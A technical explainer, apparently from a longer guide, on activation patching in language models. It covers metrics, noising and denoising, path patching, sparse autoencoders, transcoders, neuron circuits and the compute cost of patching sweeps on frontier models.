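$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The share can exceed 1, and it is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome". The shares of different components needn't add up to 1, partly because a late component's activation already reflects what earlier components did.

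Some results follow from the set-up alone. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at "The capital of" are identical in both runs, and patching them can't change anything. Patching the residual stream at the country's name before the first layer turns the Italy prompt into the France prompt, which gives a share of exactly 1. Patching it at "is" after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves out the last layer for this reason. The layers in between give the informative results. If the share falls at the country's name and rises at "is" over the same few layers, attention heads in those layers are probably moving the information from the name to "is".

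A full sweep takes many runs because each patch needs its own. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, describes patching the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at every token position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 160 pairs of prompts. On a very large model, a sweep like this takes a lot of compute.

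### What a pair of prompts can and cannot reveal

The correct answer to both prompts in the example is a capital, so the activations that make the model answer with a city are much the same in both runs, and patching them has little or no effect. A component could therefore be essential for producing a city and still get a recovered share of 0. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that represent the topic of political leaders or the need for a country as the answer.

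The researcher could look for the missing components with a different pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is". This pair traces which fact about France the model retrieves instead of the country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) observes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. It studies multiple-choice questions using two kinds of corruption, one that changes the symbol labelling the correct option and one that changes the option's content.

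The clearest evidence comes from a task studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which researchers have since used to test patching methods. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, predicts "Mary". On sentences like this, it gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, the "S-inhibition" heads use this to reduce attention to "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

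Zhang and Nanda corrupted these sentences in two ways. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the final name unchanged, it detected all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Both results are valid, because the first corruption changes which name is repeated and the second changes the names that the model has to copy.

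Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with narrow changes, which show what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, patching all components outside it at once, and checking that the behaviour persists.

A pair of prompts can also reveal behaviour unrelated to the task. For example, a model might favour "Paris" slightly whatever the country, because the word is common. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* adding mirror-image prompts so that such habits cancel out on average. If the question is which of two animals is bigger, the dataset should also include questions about which is smaller, and versions with the animals in the opposite order. In the capitals example, the researcher would use each country in the clean prompt half the time.

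### Restoring the behaviour or breaking it

The worked example used denoising, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, which here would mean running the France prompt with one activation from the Italy run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising shows whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether it is necessary to maintain it.

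Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose the answer requires two components to work together. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one destroys the answer. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. If either component can produce the answer alone, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these two cases AND and OR gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They note that most automated searches for circuits rely on noising, so they can miss part of an OR gate. They propose running both kinds of patch and using the differences to tell the gates apart.

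A "sufficient" component can also depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron detects the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. However, the neuron's cached activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so the result doesn't show that the neuron would work without the head.

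In 2026 a more exact account of the disagreement appeared. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the two directions estimate different quantities. Suppose that noising the layer-10 MLP lowers the logit difference only from +4 to +3. The four runs are then:

| Prompt for the rest of the model | MLP output from the France run | MLP output from the Italy run |
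|---|---|---|
| France | +4 | +3 |
| Italy | +2 | −3 |

The MLP's output contributes 5 logits when the rest of the model is processing the Italy prompt (the denoising result), but only 1 when it is processing the France prompt (the noising result). Subtracting the first effect from the second gives the interaction term, $4 - 2 - 3 + (-3) = -4$. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model already has the clean information, perhaps because other components also supply the answer.

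The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts barely differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by denoising and by noising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for pairs that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, and 0.919 for the Mary and John sentences with the names swapped. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small with unrelated names, the name mover head that ranked first under denoising ranked twelfth under noising.

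Using only very similar prompts can hide components that matter. With the names swapped, four relevant heads would fall outside the top 26 under noising, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about the component. They also found that AND and OR gates are too simple a picture, because interactions with the same sign can come from quite different relationships between heads. In practice, this means patching in both directions and reporting both numbers.

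### Swapping, adding noise, zeroing and averaging

Some methods need no second prompt. In an influential 2022 study of factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and then restored clean activations. In the capitals example, the noise would obscure "France" without changing it to "Italy". They concluded that MLPs in the early-middle layers retrieve facts at the last token of the subject.

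Zhang and Nanda tested how much this result depended on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped tokens instead, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens.

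Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information, and looked for signs of this in 500 sentences of the Mary and John type. The name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap they behaved normally but with the names exchanged, whereas after noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap (a share of 1.04) but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always produce the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, the swap's peak was up to four times sharper. They recommend swapping because it gives the model inputs it can normally handle, and use noise only when no suitable swap exists.

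Researchers can also overwrite an activation with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many prompts (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, possibly because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the prompts. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' original dataset repeated a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

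Removing a component takes away everything it contributes, while patching it changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the two methods measure different effects. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, when the removal is done by editing the weights, neither effect limits the size of the other without further assumptions. If several components can each change the answer, patching any one of them will change it, even though removing that component would not harm the model.

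### How to score the output

The researcher could measure the probability of "Paris" instead of the logit difference, or just record which answer comes first. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, three patches in the example would score as follows:

| Logit difference after the patch | Recovered share of logit difference | Recovered share of probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
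| −2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Rome |
| +2 | 0.71 | 0.89 | Paris |
| +3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | Paris |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference as a metric because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up. This is especially useful in exploratory experiments, where a component's small contribution should show up as a small effect. Probability understates small effects at the low end of its range, exaggerates changes in the middle, and then levels off. Checking only the model's top answer misses every change that doesn't alter that answer.

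Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads that push towards the wrong name. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped sentences, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch had almost no room to lower it. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant about −0.027 or lower. One negative head scored −0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference detected it.

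The logit difference has a weakness too, because it can rise even when a patch restores nothing. If a patch breaks the model so that it has no preference between the cities, the logit difference rises from −3 to 0, a recovered share of 0.43. Checking the two logits or log-probabilities separately would reveal this, because "Rome" would have become less likely while "Paris" gained little or nothing.

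A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens in two runs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P_{\text{patched}}(t)}.$$

This metric is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's whole output, since it penalises helpful and harmful deviations alike. But it also counts changes unrelated to capitals, such as the model becoming more likely to continue with "a". Running the model takes far more compute than calculating a score, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several metrics and investigating when they disagree.

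### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored a window of neighbouring MLP layers at a time, because single layers often have small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. Patching the layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively.

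The layers in a window may together have an effect that none has alone, or restoring them all may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Either way, the result applies to the window as a whole, so if restoring layers 8 to 12 brings back "Paris", the researcher can't conclude that layer 10 stores the capital of France. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first, and using a window only if their effects are too small to see.

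### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything later in the model. If the layer-10 MLP and a later attention head both matter for "Paris", the researcher still doesn't know whether the head uses what the MLP wrote. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates that connection:

1. Run both prompts and cache the activations.
2. Run the France prompt with the MLP's output from the Italy run, while holding the attention heads at their cached France values. Record the input that the later head would receive.
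3. Run the France prompt again with the MLP left alone, and replace only the later head's input with the recorded one. Let the model compute everything after that head normally, and measure the drop in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues held the other attention heads fixed but let the MLPs respond, so what they call a direct connection between heads can pass through an MLP. Working backwards from the output, they found the name movers by patching the path from each head to the logits, then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths from other heads to the name movers' queries. Path patching can also distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching: component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the result.

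Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the residual stream. Its output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

where all four $x$'s are normally the same input, and the subscripts only label the four paths. To test the claim that the second layer makes no use of the first, a researcher replaces $x_3$ with the corrupted input and leaves the others clean. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

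They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "N" with "athan" when "Nathan" appeared earlier. A hypothesis scores 100% if it reproduces the full model's loss on every example, and 0% if it does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant. The standard explanation of induction scored 28.2% in a two-layer model. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, so even in a model this small, an explanation that identified real connections still left out about half of what happens.

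A connection measured with everything else held constant may also change when other components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this by fixing the outputs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in all four combinations of original and replaced, like the four runs in the table above. Changing the S-inhibition head typically altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. This is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because those were between one head and the whole rest of the model. Fixing the name mover's output also excluded the main way the S-inhibition head influences the name mover, which is by changing where it attends.

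### Signs of a badly designed experiment

Several faults are visible in a write-up, or easy to check with a few more runs:

- The model can't do the task. A patch has little to restore if the model rarely says "Paris" in the first place. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded every prompt that the model got wrong.
- Patching nothing changes the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes a check that an empty patch reproduces the original probability exactly. If it doesn't, the code has a fault.
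- The tokens don't line up. If one country's name takes two tokens and the other takes one, the fifth position holds "is" in one prompt and the second half of the name in the other, so a patch there inserts an activation that belongs to a different word. When lengths have to differ, researchers can match tokens by content, as *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* does.
- The clean and corrupted scores are too close. With logit differences of +0.5 and +0.3, a patch that reaches +0.7 gets a recovered share of 2, which is mostly a result of dividing by a small number. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) describes filtering out such pairs, which left 229 of 256 in one task.
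- The average conceals opposite effects. A component that adds two logits on half the prompts and subtracts two on the rest averages zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that errors can cancel in the same way and make a poor hypothesis look good.
- There is no control patch. Any large disturbance might move the answer, so researchers should also try a random vector of the same length, or an activation from an unrelated prompt.
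- The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set one in advance. The patch had to shift the log-probability gap between the two answers by more than 1 when a constraint applied, and by no more than 1 when it didn't.
- The same prompts both suggested the circuit and confirmed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for the effect to carry over to held-out examples. For the capitals circuit, these could be new countries and new wordings, such as "France's capital city is".
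- The write-up treats a restored answer as proof of the model's usual method. Backup components can hide a real effect, and Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that a patch can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

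## Choosing the parts of the model to patch

In the capitals experiment, the researcher patched the whole output of one MLP and recovered most of the preference for "Paris". That output is a long vector that may encode the country's name, language and continent. The patch replaced everything in the vector that differed between the two prompts, so the researcher can't tell from the result which of these the later layers used, and would need to patch smaller units to find out.

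Patching the wrong units can mislead, as the two-neuron example from the first section shows. Features A, B and C had the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the clean prompt contains only B and the corrupted prompt only C. Patching neuron 2 turns C into B, while patching neuron 1 does nothing, because its value is −0.5 in both runs. A researcher might conclude that neuron 1 is irrelevant, although it helps to represent all three features. If the clean prompt contains A and the corrupted prompt B, patching neuron 1 gives (1, 0.87), which reads as A at full strength plus B at about a quarter, a mixture that neither prompt produced. Patching along the features' own directions would avoid both problems, but the researcher would first have to know them.

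Small units can also have effects too small to notice. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so patching neurons one at a time could give scores near zero even when the model gets the fact right.

| Unit | How many | Readability | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attention module or MLP | 24 in GPT-2 small | Poor, since each does many things | Nothing |
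| Attention head | 144 in GPT-2 small | Clear for some, such as the name movers | The MLPs |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 in GPT-2 small | Disputed | Attention |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | The researcher decides; 16 million for one layer of GPT-4 | Often good, judging by the text that activates it | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |
| Transcoder feature | The researcher decides; 30 million across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Similar | Attention, and errors in imitating the MLPs |
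| Piece of the weights | Depends on the training of the decomposition | Little evidence from large models | Ideally almost nothing |

The first three are parts of the model itself, and the rest come from a second round of training. More units also require more patches, which takes more compute.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with a single hidden layer. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

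$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b.$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and $f_i$ is how strongly that entry is present. In the basic version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many entries, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

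To patch one entry, the researcher computes its strength in both runs and adds the difference to the corrupted run's activation:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + \big(f_i^{\text{clean}} - f_i^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\, d_i .$$

The model continues from its own activation rather than the imperfect reconstruction, so the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$ does not degrade its output. But patching dictionary entries cannot change anything that is only in the error. A researcher can patch the error as one large extra component, and if that has a big effect, the dictionary is missing something important.

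### How much a dictionary misses

In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, put the figure for the best autoencoders of the time at between 1% and 10%. That figure is for one autoencoder at one layer, and studying circuits requires inserting several.

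Many papers made the damage look smaller by reporting "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 with the activation deleted and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 9.5 of the 10 points of added loss, or 95%, but a rise from 2 to 2.5 is very large for a language model. Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that effective compute was the better measure. Nanda also thought the criticism seemed right, but said the correct scaling curve for the conversion is hard to find.

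The closest comparison from 2026 is for neurons. Tigges and colleagues removed the weaker activations and measured a 2.9% rise in loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. By that law, a tenfold cut in compute raises loss by about 12%, and a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. The conversion is crude because the law was fitted to much older models. Tigges and colleagues also left untouched a sub-network that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

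### Splitting, absorption and other faults

A larger dictionary adds missing features and also divides existing ones, an effect called feature splitting. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three entries, one of which responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Nobody has a principled way to decide which size is right. Splitting complicates patching because it can divide one large effect among several entries that each look unimportant.

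Feature absorption is harder to notice. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary entry that seemed to detect words beginning with "S" but was inactive on "short". The dictionary had a separate entry for "short", which included the information about the first letter. The training loss encourages this. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1. Using an entry for each adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single entry of length 1 pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only about 1.41. An auditor could be misled by an entry that appears to detect deception in general but is inactive on some common kind of deception that has its own entry.

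The entries a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting values. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their entries. It is hard to see the entries as the model's own parts if another run would have produced a different list, though they might still be useful. Barez and colleagues also discuss duplicate entries and dead entries, which never activate.

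The training text also affects the dictionary. Connor Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that a dictionary trained on chat data could express a small chat model's refusal direction with a few entries, whereas one trained on general web text could not. A ready-made dictionary that an auditor downloads may therefore lack the concepts that matter in the setting they are investigating.

Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute and storage. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 dictionaries released in 2024, with about 15% of the compute it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, required about 110 petabytes of storage. Anthropic said in 2024 that finding all the features in one of its models with its method at the time would take far more compute than training the model had.

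### Google DeepMind's negative results

The dictionaries also did worse than a simpler method on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in what users write. Google DeepMind's team reported this result in March 2025. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and tested them on others, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

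The team then trained new dictionaries on chat data, which closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the raw activations also generalised worse. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who patches dictionary entries, because it suggests that the reconstruction error contained some of the information about harmful intent. The team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoder research, and in December announced the wider change of direction that Nanda and colleagues describe.

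Other groups got similar results that year. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage from using dictionary entries. On the AxBench benchmark, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model steered it better than any method they tested that used its internals, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or detecting concepts.

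These comparisons all start with a known concept, and usually with labelled examples of it, which are the conditions in which probes work best. The Google DeepMind team still defended using dictionaries for exploration, when nobody knows what to look for. Its own dictionaries had helped it find accidental patterns in datasets that can make a detector seem better than it is. Gemma Scope 2 came out after the change of priorities, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included new work on sparse autoencoders in June.

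### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A transcoder imitates the MLP, so it describes a step of the computation instead of a single activation. It converts the MLP's input into a sparse list of features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. Since these features read from the residual stream and write back to it, the direct effect of one feature on a later one depends on how well the first feature's output direction matches the second's input direction. A researcher can calculate this match from the transcoders' weights, and so could trace a connection from a feature for "France" to a feature for "Paris".

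Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k}.$$

A feature that persists across ten layers can then appear once in the explanation instead of ten times. The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model with 18 layers. One of their prompts for Haiku was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The method works as follows:

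1. Train the transcoder on the model's activations, and put it in place of all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement model and freeze them, along with the scaling factors from the normalisation steps.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. These differences are called error nodes. The replacement model now reproduces the original exactly, but only on this prompt.
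4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. With attention frozen, the input to a feature is just a sum. If "Texas" contributes 3, "capital" 2 and an error node 1, the input to a feature that promotes "Austin" is 6 (invented numbers). Drawing these contributions as arrows gives the attribution graph.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output, and group related features by hand.
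6. Test the graph by changing the features in the original model.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If the graph is right, the model first computed the state and then its capital. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, and the model output "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

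Anthropic reported that, without the corrections in the third step, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token only about half the time. Pruning typically removed about nine in ten nodes, with a drop of about 20% in the share of behaviour explained. The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Understanding the graph for a prompt of even a few dozen words could take a few hours.

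The researchers add whatever is needed to produce the exact match in the third step, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. An important step could be inside an error node, where nobody can interpret it. The transcoder may also compute the same output as the MLP in a different way, which is why the last step uses the original model. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show that information about Texas reached the last position but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas" to get it. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension that divides each query–key score into contributions from pairs of features.

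### The renewed case for single neurons

Circuit tracing needs a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, partly because researchers assumed that the model's own neurons each mixed too many concepts to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without a transcoder. They found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. On questions like the Dallas one, they found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

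Neurons are also convenient to patch. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the formula for patching a dictionary entry applies directly, with no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that these output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they traced a fact through many neurons, the neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. An explanation made of neurons might therefore be long but readable.

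Cammarata makes the strongest claim. In recent models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

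Part of that difference comes from better tools, and part must come from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and regards it as one job that has branched. That seems reasonable for somebody who has watched the neuron develop, but somebody who sees only the finished neuron might call it two jobs and would find it hard to predict the next branch. He says the percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on such thresholds, including how far to count weak activations.

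Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict the neurons' behavior. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the range where a neuron is strongly active, simulating it from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The simulation result is the most useful for patching because it measures the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% accuracy is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast. A much better test of a description of a Colorado neuron would be whether the judge could use it to tell text about Colorado from text about Utah.

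*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes reactions from critics who doubt that any of this changes the larger picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of interactions between them produce an answer.

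inneratom-ai raises a more specific doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron there may look selective because the router, the part that assigns tokens to sub-networks, sends it only similar tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which routing depends much less on the token.

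The best unit to patch may depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and overlapping features in both places would cause too much interference. If so, a researcher could patch individual neurons inside the MLPs but would still need learned directions for the residual stream. The argument is theoretical and based partly on toy models, but it would explain why some researchers have favored neurons and others dictionaries, depending on which part of the model they studied.

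### Dividing the weights, or training sparser ones

Another approach divides the weights instead of the activations. Researchers write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. In stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2025, a second network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input. Training shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. It also rewards having as few important pieces as possible, while keeping the sum of all the pieces close to the original weights.

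The number $v_c \cdot h$ is the piece's activation, so a researcher can patch it like a neuron's. This method has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder because the pieces are parts of the model's computation and together should account for almost all of it. Linsefors points out that VPD, a newer method of this kind from Goodfire, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each neuron contains many separate mechanisms. Researchers don't yet know whether the method works on a frontier model.

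Developers could also train the model to be readable from the start. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025), researchers forced most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, they found small circuits that could still do the task after they removed the rest of the model. One circuit chose the quotation mark to close a string in Python code. It detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and used an attention head to copy that information to the end. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

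The researchers estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. No developer would accept that for a frontier model. The team has suggested training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned connections between their activations, so that a change in the readable sparse model produces a corresponding change in the existing one. An auditor would then have to establish that both models compute the answer in the same way, a problem that transcoders already have.

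## The cost and engineering of patching very large models

Sparse models like OpenAI's are too expensive to replace frontier models, so for now researchers have to patch the frontier models themselves. In a 12-layer model, they can patch every attention head. A frontier model has far more units, and patching them all can cost more than most researchers can afford.

### What an exhaustive sweep costs

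In an exhaustive sweep, a researcher patches every unit in every layer at every token position, one at a time. With $L$ layers, $U$ units per layer and $T$ tokens, that takes $L \times U \times T$ patches. Each patch needs about one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the prompt. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per token for each active parameter. The active parameters are the weights the model uses on a given token, which in a mixture of experts are a small share of the total. With $P$ active parameters,

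$$\text{operations} \approx (L \times U \times T) \times 2PT = 2PLU\,T^2 .$$

Doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the total patching time, because there are twice as many positions to patch and each pass takes twice as long.

Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and 100 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a similar depth of 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Patching each of the 65 units in every layer at every position of a 1,000-token prompt requires 6.5 million patches, each taking about $10^{14}$ operations. A GPU might sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so it would need a quarter of a second per patch and about 450 hours to sweep one pair of prompts. A hundred pairs would take 45,000 GPU-hours.

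If the researcher patches neurons instead, with 50,000 per layer, the sweep needs 5 billion patches and about 350,000 GPU-hours, or 40 years on one GPU. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the neuron sweep costs over $1 million, compared with about $1,350 for the first sweep. Real models have similar numbers of neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

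The estimate of 450 hours is probably too low. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed, the hypothetical sweep's 6.5 billion tokens, about the length of English Wikipedia by Goodfire's count, would take around 1,030 GPU-hours. Kimi K2 Thinking probably also needs less arithmetic per token, since a later version, Kimi K2.5, has only 32 billion active parameters (Willison, 2026).

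### Making the sweep cheaper

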